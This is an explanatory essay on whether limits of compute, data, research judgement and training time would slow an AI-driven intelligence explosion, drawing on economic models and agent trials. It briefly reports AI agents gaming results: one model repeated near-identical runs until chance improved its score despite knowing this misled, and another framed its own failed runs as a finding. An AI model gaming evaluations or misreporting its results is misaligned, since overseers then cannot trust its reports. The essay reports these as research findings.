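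But the companies were also training much larger models, and an experiment may have to be reasonably large to be informative about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If a company gets ten times as many chips but its models take ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate implies that extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments.

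Each estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu think the raw-compute version rests on better data. But if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The high estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. One alternative method lowers it to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

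The low estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, but it depends heavily on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. It also puts the size of training runs on both sides of the equation, so training-run size is bound to explain most of the variation and leave little for prices. Getting the ratio wrong would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the low estimate could be badly wrong if it changed much over the decade.

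The other data are rough too, because the employee counts don't separate researchers from other staff and many of the wages come from sources such as job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu draw no firm conclusion about which version is right, and the data leave open whether a shortage of compute will stop the loop.

### Where the compute goes

Companies' spending shows how much they value experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. It put the total at about $5 billion, based on press reports of OpenAI's finances, and made its own estimates of what it cost to train the models that OpenAI released.

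*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. Final runs took about 12% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest paid for testing ideas, generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

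Going by these figures, a company probably couldn't run many more experiments by reassigning its existing chips. If OpenAI had given up final training runs in 2024, it would have had only 11% more compute for the rest of its research. If it had also taken the chips that served its customers, the increase would have been about 50%. That is small compared with a hundredfold increase in labour, and the company could do it only once.

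More recent evidence from inside OpenAI also suggests that chips are scarce. *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had grown significantly too, so the record doesn't show that AI agents were getting more experiments out of the same chips.

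That month, new security restrictions cut the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's Astra models by 59% within a week. Similar work on other models expanded enough to make up about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had plenty of other work ready for the spare chips, though we can't tell from this how valuable that work was.

### Getting more from the same chips

Economists have estimated σ for many other industries. Davidson reports a range of about −1.2 to −0.15 for ρ, which implies that unlimited labour could speed up progress by between 2 and 100 times. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing, which limits the speed-up to roughly six times.

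Davidson argues that such figures can't settle what will happen in AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

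Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to adapt their ways of working to a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since they would have to test new ways of working, and some of those tests would need compute.

AI researchers could save compute on individual experiments. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments, each using one unit of compute, and 80 of them fail. If AI can recognise each failure a quarter of the way through and stop it, the experiments take 40 units instead of 100, and the company can run two and a half times as many with the same compute. Choosing better ideas to test would save more, as would testing them on smaller models, if the results carry over to large ones. But, as sceptics argue, the savings from stopping failures early run out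 once researchers have removed most of the waste.

Better algorithms are a more lasting way to save compute. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also halves the compute needed to experiment on such models, so the number of experiments can double along with the number of AI researchers. Because both inputs rise together, it doesn't matter how well one can replace the other, and the threshold goes back to r = 1.

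Better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If every experiment must use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments, because the experiments and the largest run still use the same chips. Much of the disagreement about compute bottlenecks therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models.

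Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run significantly fewer of these experiments. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it doesn't seem to have.

Davidson therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of compute would hardly slow the early part of an explosion but could well stop it later. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

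The estimate of ρ relies partly on working backwards from how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress. Davidson finds a limit below ten times implausible and even a limit of 30 somewhat implausible, so he concludes that ρ can't be very negative. He bases this judgement on thinking through what such researchers could do and on talking to AI researchers, not on data.

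The limits also depend on α, which Davidson sets at 0.5. If both inputs start at 1 and companies spend efficiently, α equals compute's share of research costs. Ho and Whitfill estimate that share at two thirds, which lowers the maximum speed-up at a ρ of −0.2 from 32 times to 7.6 times. Compute could therefore become a serious constraint much earlier than Davidson expects, even if the estimate of ρ is right.

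### When small tests mislead

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, offers a different explanation of why progress hasn't slowed. The experiments that leading companies call small have grown too, and may now use hundreds of advanced chips. That may be large enough to show which ideas will work in a full training run. On this view, researchers can do without constant frontier-scale tests as long as their smaller experiments keep growing.

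Josephson and colleagues reviewed published improvements to language models and tested several of them on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at every size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. They estimate that perhaps 99% of the total gain in the literature came from improvements that do little or nothing at small scale, mostly the Transformer and designs derived from it. The experiments used only one size of model and left out reinforcement learning, where the pattern may be different.

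Small experiments can sometimes reveal an improvement that helps mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues used small models of several sizes to measure how the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they already knew what to look for. An AI testing thousands of unfamiliar ideas would have to choose which to try at several sizes, and would miss any whose advantage appears only in models too large for it to test with the computing power it has.

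Discovering a better algorithm also doesn't help much if the company lacks the compute to use it. The usual assumption is that ability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, C = A × T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, as in the usual model. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more, because ability cannot exceed T², which is 100. At that point, a large number of AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without making the next model any more capable.

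The unused algorithms would still be valuable later. If the company doubled its training compute to 20, ability would quadruple to 400, rather than double as in the usual model. A chip shortage could therefore hold back progress for a while and then make each new delivery of chips more valuable than usual. This would be another kind of growth spurt, and the supply of hardware would determine its timing.

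Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because companies expected to have more compute every year and so had little incentive to look for methods that make the most of small training runs. If AI had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, it might direct its research towards such methods, as university laboratories do to some extent now. The experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, offers some support for this. According to Josephson, the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable model from Meta took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at large scale, so its success doesn't show how far a company could get with small runs.

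### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data and should now run experiments. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each team discovers. Labour would be a good substitute for chips if teams with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, but not if their progress fell almost in proportion to their compute.

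Another proposal is to develop algorithms in small training runs and check how well they work in larger ones. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. It would also be hard to reproduce the conditions that matter most in a trial with human teams, because labour would have to be thousands of times more abundant relative to chips than it is now.

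In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised trials of labour and compute among the evidence they would like companies to produce. They suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, which would make the trials cheaper and let a company vary the amount of labour far more widely. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Answers of 20%, 70% and 100% respectively would suggest that compute was already the tighter constraint, although they would still be opinions rather than measurements.

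### If the supply of chips slows

The stock of chips is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The supply of AI labour is therefore growing faster than the raw compute for testing ideas, even before counting better algorithms.

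The leading companies have been expanding faster than the market. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. They can do this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, because most AI compute probably goes to other uses, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. If the leading companies had 40% of it, taking all the rest would give them two and a half times as much, or about one more year of growth at the current rate. After that, they could keep up this pace only if the whole industry built faster, and it is already spending nearly $1 trillion a year.

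Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to AI progress. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. In their model:

Growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here s is the percentage rise in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1%. More compute helps directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. If s and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every fourteen.

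Whitfill and colleagues checked whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship was roughly the same in both families over a 10,000-fold range of training compute, with some levelling off at the top of the range. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than on the earlier trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

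These dates are probably too late. The forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months, and time horizons have since grown faster, so AI should pass more of the milestones before any slowdown in 2028. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't make up for any of the missing chips. If they could, the delays would be shorter.

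## Could data or human judgement be the bottleneck?

Even a company with unlimited chips would need good training data and good judgement about which experiments to run. Some sceptics think the feedback loop will stall for lack of one or the other.

### How much progress comes from data?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever improvement extra compute can't explain. That leftover includes the effect of better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer".

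*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of the gains attributed to algorithms. Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older model Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training included vast numbers of AI-written maths, coding and multiple-choice questions much like those in benchmarks. Millidge compares this to coaching a child for an exam from birth. He bases his argument on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same amount of compute.

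The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* ran much the same test, using public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. By that measure, data supplied about two thirds of the doublings in efficiency. Improving both together raised efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

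The experiment used small models and covered only the main training run, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2024. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from poor material as well as good. The comparison starts two years after the Transformer's invention, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the Transformer's importance.

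A large role for data doesn't necessarily weaken the feedback loop. As the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, much of the work on data consists of training models on different datasets and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same scrape of the web, and selecting from a fixed body of text can only improve models so much.

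### The case for a data bottleneck

Future gains may depend on data that doesn't exist yet. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the former AI policy researcher Tom Reed argues that the need to collect this data will slow an intelligence explosion. AI research draws on skills that people learn on the job, from designing experiments to running enormous computing clusters, and little of that knowledge is written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. Delays like these could add several years to takeoff.

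Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Some of these tasks train models to resist instructions hidden in the text they read. Building those tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says there is a limited number of them to hire. He warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

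AI companies are using money and compute to try to overcome the data bottleneck. The site Transformer puts their spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, and cites guesses that generating data takes about 20% of their compute. Tom Davidson of Forethought told the site that "the market economy will find a way".

### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more examples of a familiar kind (quantity), better examples (quality), or examples of skills that its data doesn't show at all (coverage). The likely shortage changes as AI advances.

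| Phase | Data that may be missing | Delay Forethought expects |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up until AI matches people at AI research | Examples of the less visible parts of research, such as judging ideas | Possibly significant |
| Software intelligence explosion | Material on newly invented methods, and examples better than an expert could produce | Probably no more than a doubling of its length |
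| Broad deployment | Records of how people do thousands of different jobs | AI learns most work in competitive industries within a year |

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem during a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms need less data as well as less compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

A more serious problem is that training data would not cover newly invented methods. Today's models are good at using current methods because people have written millions of posts and billions of lines of code that explain or use them. If AI invented a replacement for the Transformer, no such material would exist for it. An AI that matched human researchers on the old methods could therefore fall behind them on the new ones. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". A company could address this by having AI write a large and varied set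 of examples, or by developing models that learn from fewer examples, but either would take time.

Data quality could become a problem because companies have been improving their data by bringing it closer to the level of the best human experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer than usual.

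Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, but better data is harder to make, so each step takes 50% longer. The steps then take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second is still four times as fast as the first.

This works only if every step becomes harder by about the same factor. Suppose r is 1.2, and two thirds of the efficiency gains behind that figure came from data. If each doubling of research effort now brings only half as much gain from data, r falls to 0.8 and the loop no longer accelerates. Forethought also gives an argument that r could rise once AI is past expert level. If data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches that level, past estimates of r already include that difficulty. Nobody has measured which of these is closer to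 the truth. But in many areas data is already near expert level, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect on r is probably small.

### Where the predictions differ

Forethought and the sceptics agree that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. They disagree about what happens once it is automated, so we couldn't tell from a delay who is right.

Forethought expects AI researchers to find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever takes in, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The same learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, a method developed on digital tasks inside a data centre should also work for real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their work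 for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

Sceptics doubt that a method developed on digital tasks would carry over so easily. Transformer cites self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop even with methods similar to those that mastered chess in hours. Developers can't let cars learn by crashing, the way a chess program can learn by harmlessly losing millions of games. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field.

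If Forethought is right, the number of examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job should fall sharply once AI does most of the research, and companies should be able to spend less on experts for each new skill, whereas Reed and Patel's view implies that every new field will need its own long round of data collection. The sceptics expect transforming the world to take from about five years to 20 or more, while the optimists expect it to take months. Forethought admits that it is unclear how much less data language models need now than they used to, which is a weak point in its case because the case relies heavily on models needing less data over time.

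A commenter on Forethought's article also argued that as a field advances, its researchers have to develop good judgement about new methods from very few examples. If AI can't do that, an explosion may be impossible until AI learns as efficiently as a person, so the explosion couldn't be how AI gains that ability.

### Research taste

Researchers often call this kind of judgement "taste". It includes choosing what to try, noticing which results matter and knowing when a result is wrong.

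Epoch AI found a clear example of the last of these when it tested models on its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The code worked, but a competent researcher would have been suspicious of the result.

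In the October round of its trial, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded the work as it would grade an employee's, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average of 65%. They were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

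In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a few weeks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but still below Epoch's standard for its employees. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to check itself.

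Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so these tasks are an imperfect guide to work inside an AI company. A model can also score highly by doing well on the easier parts of a task. For example, the models in the October round could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

### Giving agents a whole research project

Taste is hard to test with an automatic score because part of the skill is deciding what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study for a project called CRUX, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote them grade its work. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model,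 extra money for chips and full access to the web.

Both of the agent's papers were rejected, with scores of two and one out of six. The agent had done all the engineering without help, and its early ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But it tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided they had failed, and gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. It then stuck with weaker ideas for the remaining days.

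The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. They never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats, though it finished both projects with hours to spare and more than half of its model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agent's supporting software could also have been at fault, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions with OpenAI's own software. Blind review would have removed some of the bias, but it is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

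*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a more objective result. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their own records show that they knew this was misleading.

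Besides ideas, the models lacked some of the skills needed to carry out the published method. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still couldn't match its results, and neither could Fable 5 when the testers gave it the text.

Anthropic's evidence is more favourable to AI. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Favaro and Clark compare research decisions by people and by models. The models' decisions came out ahead in 50% of comparisons in 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This considerable improvement is compatible with the CRUX results, because an agent can make good individual decisions and still fail to notice, over several days, that its project has gone wrong.

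### Will people keep the hard part?

Nathan Lambert expects judgement to remain the limit. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his AI newsletter Interconnects, he argues that AI will become central to AI research but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive.

Lambert argues, in part, that agents are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model's measured accuracy can improve without the model becoming more useful. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which a company has to gain without making the model worse at something else.

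Lambert also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher might direct three or four agents very productively, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day. He thinks AI managers would soon run short of worthwhile tasks too, since similar models tend to produce similar ideas. People would also still decide which projects get the most expensive computing time.

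This is a good description of research in which people supervise agents, but a weaker forecast, because it assumes that AI won't learn to manage many goals at once. The evidence for that assumption comes from models that companies keep replacing.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the CRUX researchers, reach a similar conclusion in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology). They expect AI to speed up narrow work with a clear measure of success, such as making models cheaper to run, but don't think this will lead to explosive progress. On this view, people keep the work that is hard to specify. They acknowledge that their well-known position in this debate could influence their research. They also leave open whether AI progress depends on the open-ended work their agents failed at.

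### Do proofs show judgement?

Limits on AI have tended not to last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to *The Epoch Brief*, the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Epoch dropped one task from the trial on its own work because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try.

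The proofs of autumn 2026 are more impressive. Besides the result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Nobody finds proofs like these by trying steps at random, so the AI must have had a form of taste, in the sense of some ability to tell which approaches were promising.

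But bad judgement matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can check a formal proof reliably. Suppose an AI tries 10,000 ideas and one in 1,000 is right. With a perfect test, it finds about ten right answers and discards the rest. Judgement matters much more when the test is poor. If 5% of the wrong ideas also pass, the AI still finds the ten right answers, but about 500 wrong ones come with them, so only 2% of its apparent discoveries are real. If better judgement meant that one idea in 20 was right, about half would be real.

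Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that the steps are valid. Someone must also check that the formal statement captures the original question. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI examined the formal version and affirmed it.

Success on checkable problems is therefore only modest evidence of judgement elsewhere. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the ECI, but differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work. Even between two checkable fields, skill carries over unevenly. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, at its release, had set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

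Results in AI research are harder to check than formal proofs, but easier to check than answers to open-ended questions. A company eventually finds out whether a new method produces a better model, but full tests are slow and expensive. With enough chips, it could make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try by testing more of them, so weak judgement makes a shortage of compute worse.

The results of past experiments may also help to train better judgement. A company can hide the outcome of an old experiment, ask a model to predict it and reward correct predictions. AI systems already beat experts at some predictions of this kind in the test that Chan and colleagues cite. Such training should work best for decisions that researchers make often and can check soon afterwards. It helps much less with new kinds of design whose value appears only at full scale, because there are few past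 cases to learn from.

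## How fast can one round of improvement go?

A better model can't help with research until it exists, and making it takes time. Experiments have to finish, the model has to train, and people or other AI systems have to check the result. More chips and better judgement can shorten these waits, but probably can't remove them.

### Generation time

The Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately produced more research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead divides improvement into rounds and compares them to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes them well enough. A round of AI improvement may take months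 or years, so its length matters much more.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In his model, ability after each round is:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here Aₙ is ability after n rounds, f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next one, and Tₙ is the time the nth round takes. Ability reaches infinity by some finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

- The round times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit in before that date.
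- The gains add up to an infinite total, so ability has no ceiling.

After a finite number of rounds, ability is the sum of finitely many finite gains, so it is finite. If the gains have a finite total, ability can't exceed that total, however many rounds there are.

Even large gains per round can't make ability infinite in a finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. Suppose the rounds follow the earlier series of 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. A company would complete 82 rounds in the first five years and more than 12,000 in the first ten. Its AI's ability would still be finite on every date, even if each round multiplied it by a million.

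Growth can therefore outpace any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose ability starts at 10 and each six-month round squares it. It reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million after 18 months. Its average doubling time falls from 1.8 months in the first round to 0.9 in the second and 0.45 in the third. Ability never reaches infinity because each round still takes six months. In the Jones equation, by contrast, with AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth that outpaces every exponential always leads to infinity.

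Ord concludes that a rising growth rate is poor evidence that ability will become infinite. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, ability would still be finite on every date. Measurements over a limited period can't settle the question either, because the answer depends on how gains and round times behave later. Hardly anyone expects real ability to become infinite, so the theorem is most useful for showing how much depends on the length of the shortest possible round.

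### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of rounds that get shorter. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes this happen. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

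The result changes completely if no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Length without a floor, in months | Finished at month | Length with a three-month floor | Finished at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4th | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |

The two cases are identical for the first 45 months, so nobody could tell them apart by measuring computer speed during that time. At month 48, when speed in the first case becomes infinite, computers in the second are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows at a constant rate of four doublings a year, or sixteenfold.

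The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later showed that the doublings needn't shorten so regularly. The rounds still take a finite total time if the machines of the nth round are n² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only n times as fast. Ord points out that, in practice, each doubling of chip performance has also needed more researchers and more money than the last, and that factories need time to start making a new kind of chip.

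### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and that it would divide an intelligence explosion into phases:

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
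4. Ability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

If each round of improvement raises an AI's ability by half, ability grows 1.5-fold in a year with 12-month rounds and about 130-fold with one-month rounds. The second figure assumes that AI can do a year's worth of research in a month. If a company instead split the same year's work into twelve rounds, each would raise ability by about 3.4% and the year's total would be no higher, although researchers could use each improvement sooner.

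An AI agent can already rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, and then use the new version to rewrite it again. Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, replacing the technology that prints circuits onto chips could take decades. Most of the debate is about rounds between these extremes, especially how long it takes to make a new model.

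### How long each step takes

A single small experiment can finish in minutes, but a useful series of them takes longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models that worked alone on better training methods for a small language model, in a variant of the contest METR used. Their best runs lasted from under a day to nearly nine days. Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 8.7 days. It had covered about half of that distance after 24 hours.

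Pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, has taken about three months for many leading models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 trained for 95 days, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model for 89, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, for 90. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4. Companies have evidently used extra chips to train larger models rather than to finish sooner, so the length of the run is partly their choice.

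A company can also improve a model without repeating pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, which came out about eleven months later. After pretraining, the two predicted unseen text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted the company's own code. Prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then.

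Reinforcement learning also takes a minimum amount of time, because a model writes one piece of text at a time and each piece depends on the ones before. More chips let it attempt more tasks at once, but they speed up a single attempt only to a certain point. Suppose a model writes 100 pieces a second and a task takes a million. One attempt then lasts nearly three hours. If training needs 1,000 updates in a row, each based on fresh attempts, it takes about 116 days at that speed, however many chips the company has. Developers can shorten this by overlapping some of the work or making the model write faster, but training on longer tasks lengthens it.

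The next steps are testing and release. A company can use a new model in its own research before customers get it, so a delayed release needn't delay the next round. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release. This would directly slow the feedback loop only if the vetting also covered use inside the company.

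### The longest training run worth doing

A company that starts training today commits itself to today's methods. If it waits, it can use better methods and chips, but it has less time to train before any given deadline. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out where these effects balance. Delaying a run of length L by one day costs a fraction 1/L of the training time. It also improves the methods and chips by a fraction g, their combined daily growth rate. The best length is therefore:

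L = 1/g

Epoch AI later put more recent figures into this model. In those figures, algorithmic efficiency triples every year (a continuous growth rate of about 1.10) and chips improve 1.35-fold a year (about 0.30). Together they give g = 1.40 a year, so the longest run worth doing lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6 to 14 months. Training runs for leading language models had been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach this limit around May 2027.

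The formula also implies that faster progress should make training runs shorter. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, g would rise to about 11.3 and the longest run worth doing would fall to 32 days. A longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later with better methods.

It is unclear how far companies follow this logic. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the model against past training runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but the data didn't support its account of how developers choose a length. The formula is therefore safer to treat as a reason for companies to shorten their runs than as a prediction that they will.

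### Does each new model have to start from scratch?

Some sceptics argue that training time will stop the loop from accelerating. Even if AI researchers find new methods in days, they have to wait months for a model that uses them.

Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. Suppose a training run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. The company could cut the next run to 20 days and have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into eight months, or into 20 months if each takes nine tenths as long.

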